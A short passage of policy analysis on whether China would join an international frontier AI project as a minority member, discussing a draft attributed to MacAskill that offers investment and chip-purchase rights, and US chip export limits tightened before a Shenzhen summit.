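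China is therefore the follower in the joining game, but its prospects are better than one would expect from its data centres. It would probably accept a minority share only if it got something it could not get by continuing alone. MacAskill's draft would let China invest in the project and give every member the right to buy frontier chips. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on selling those chips to China.
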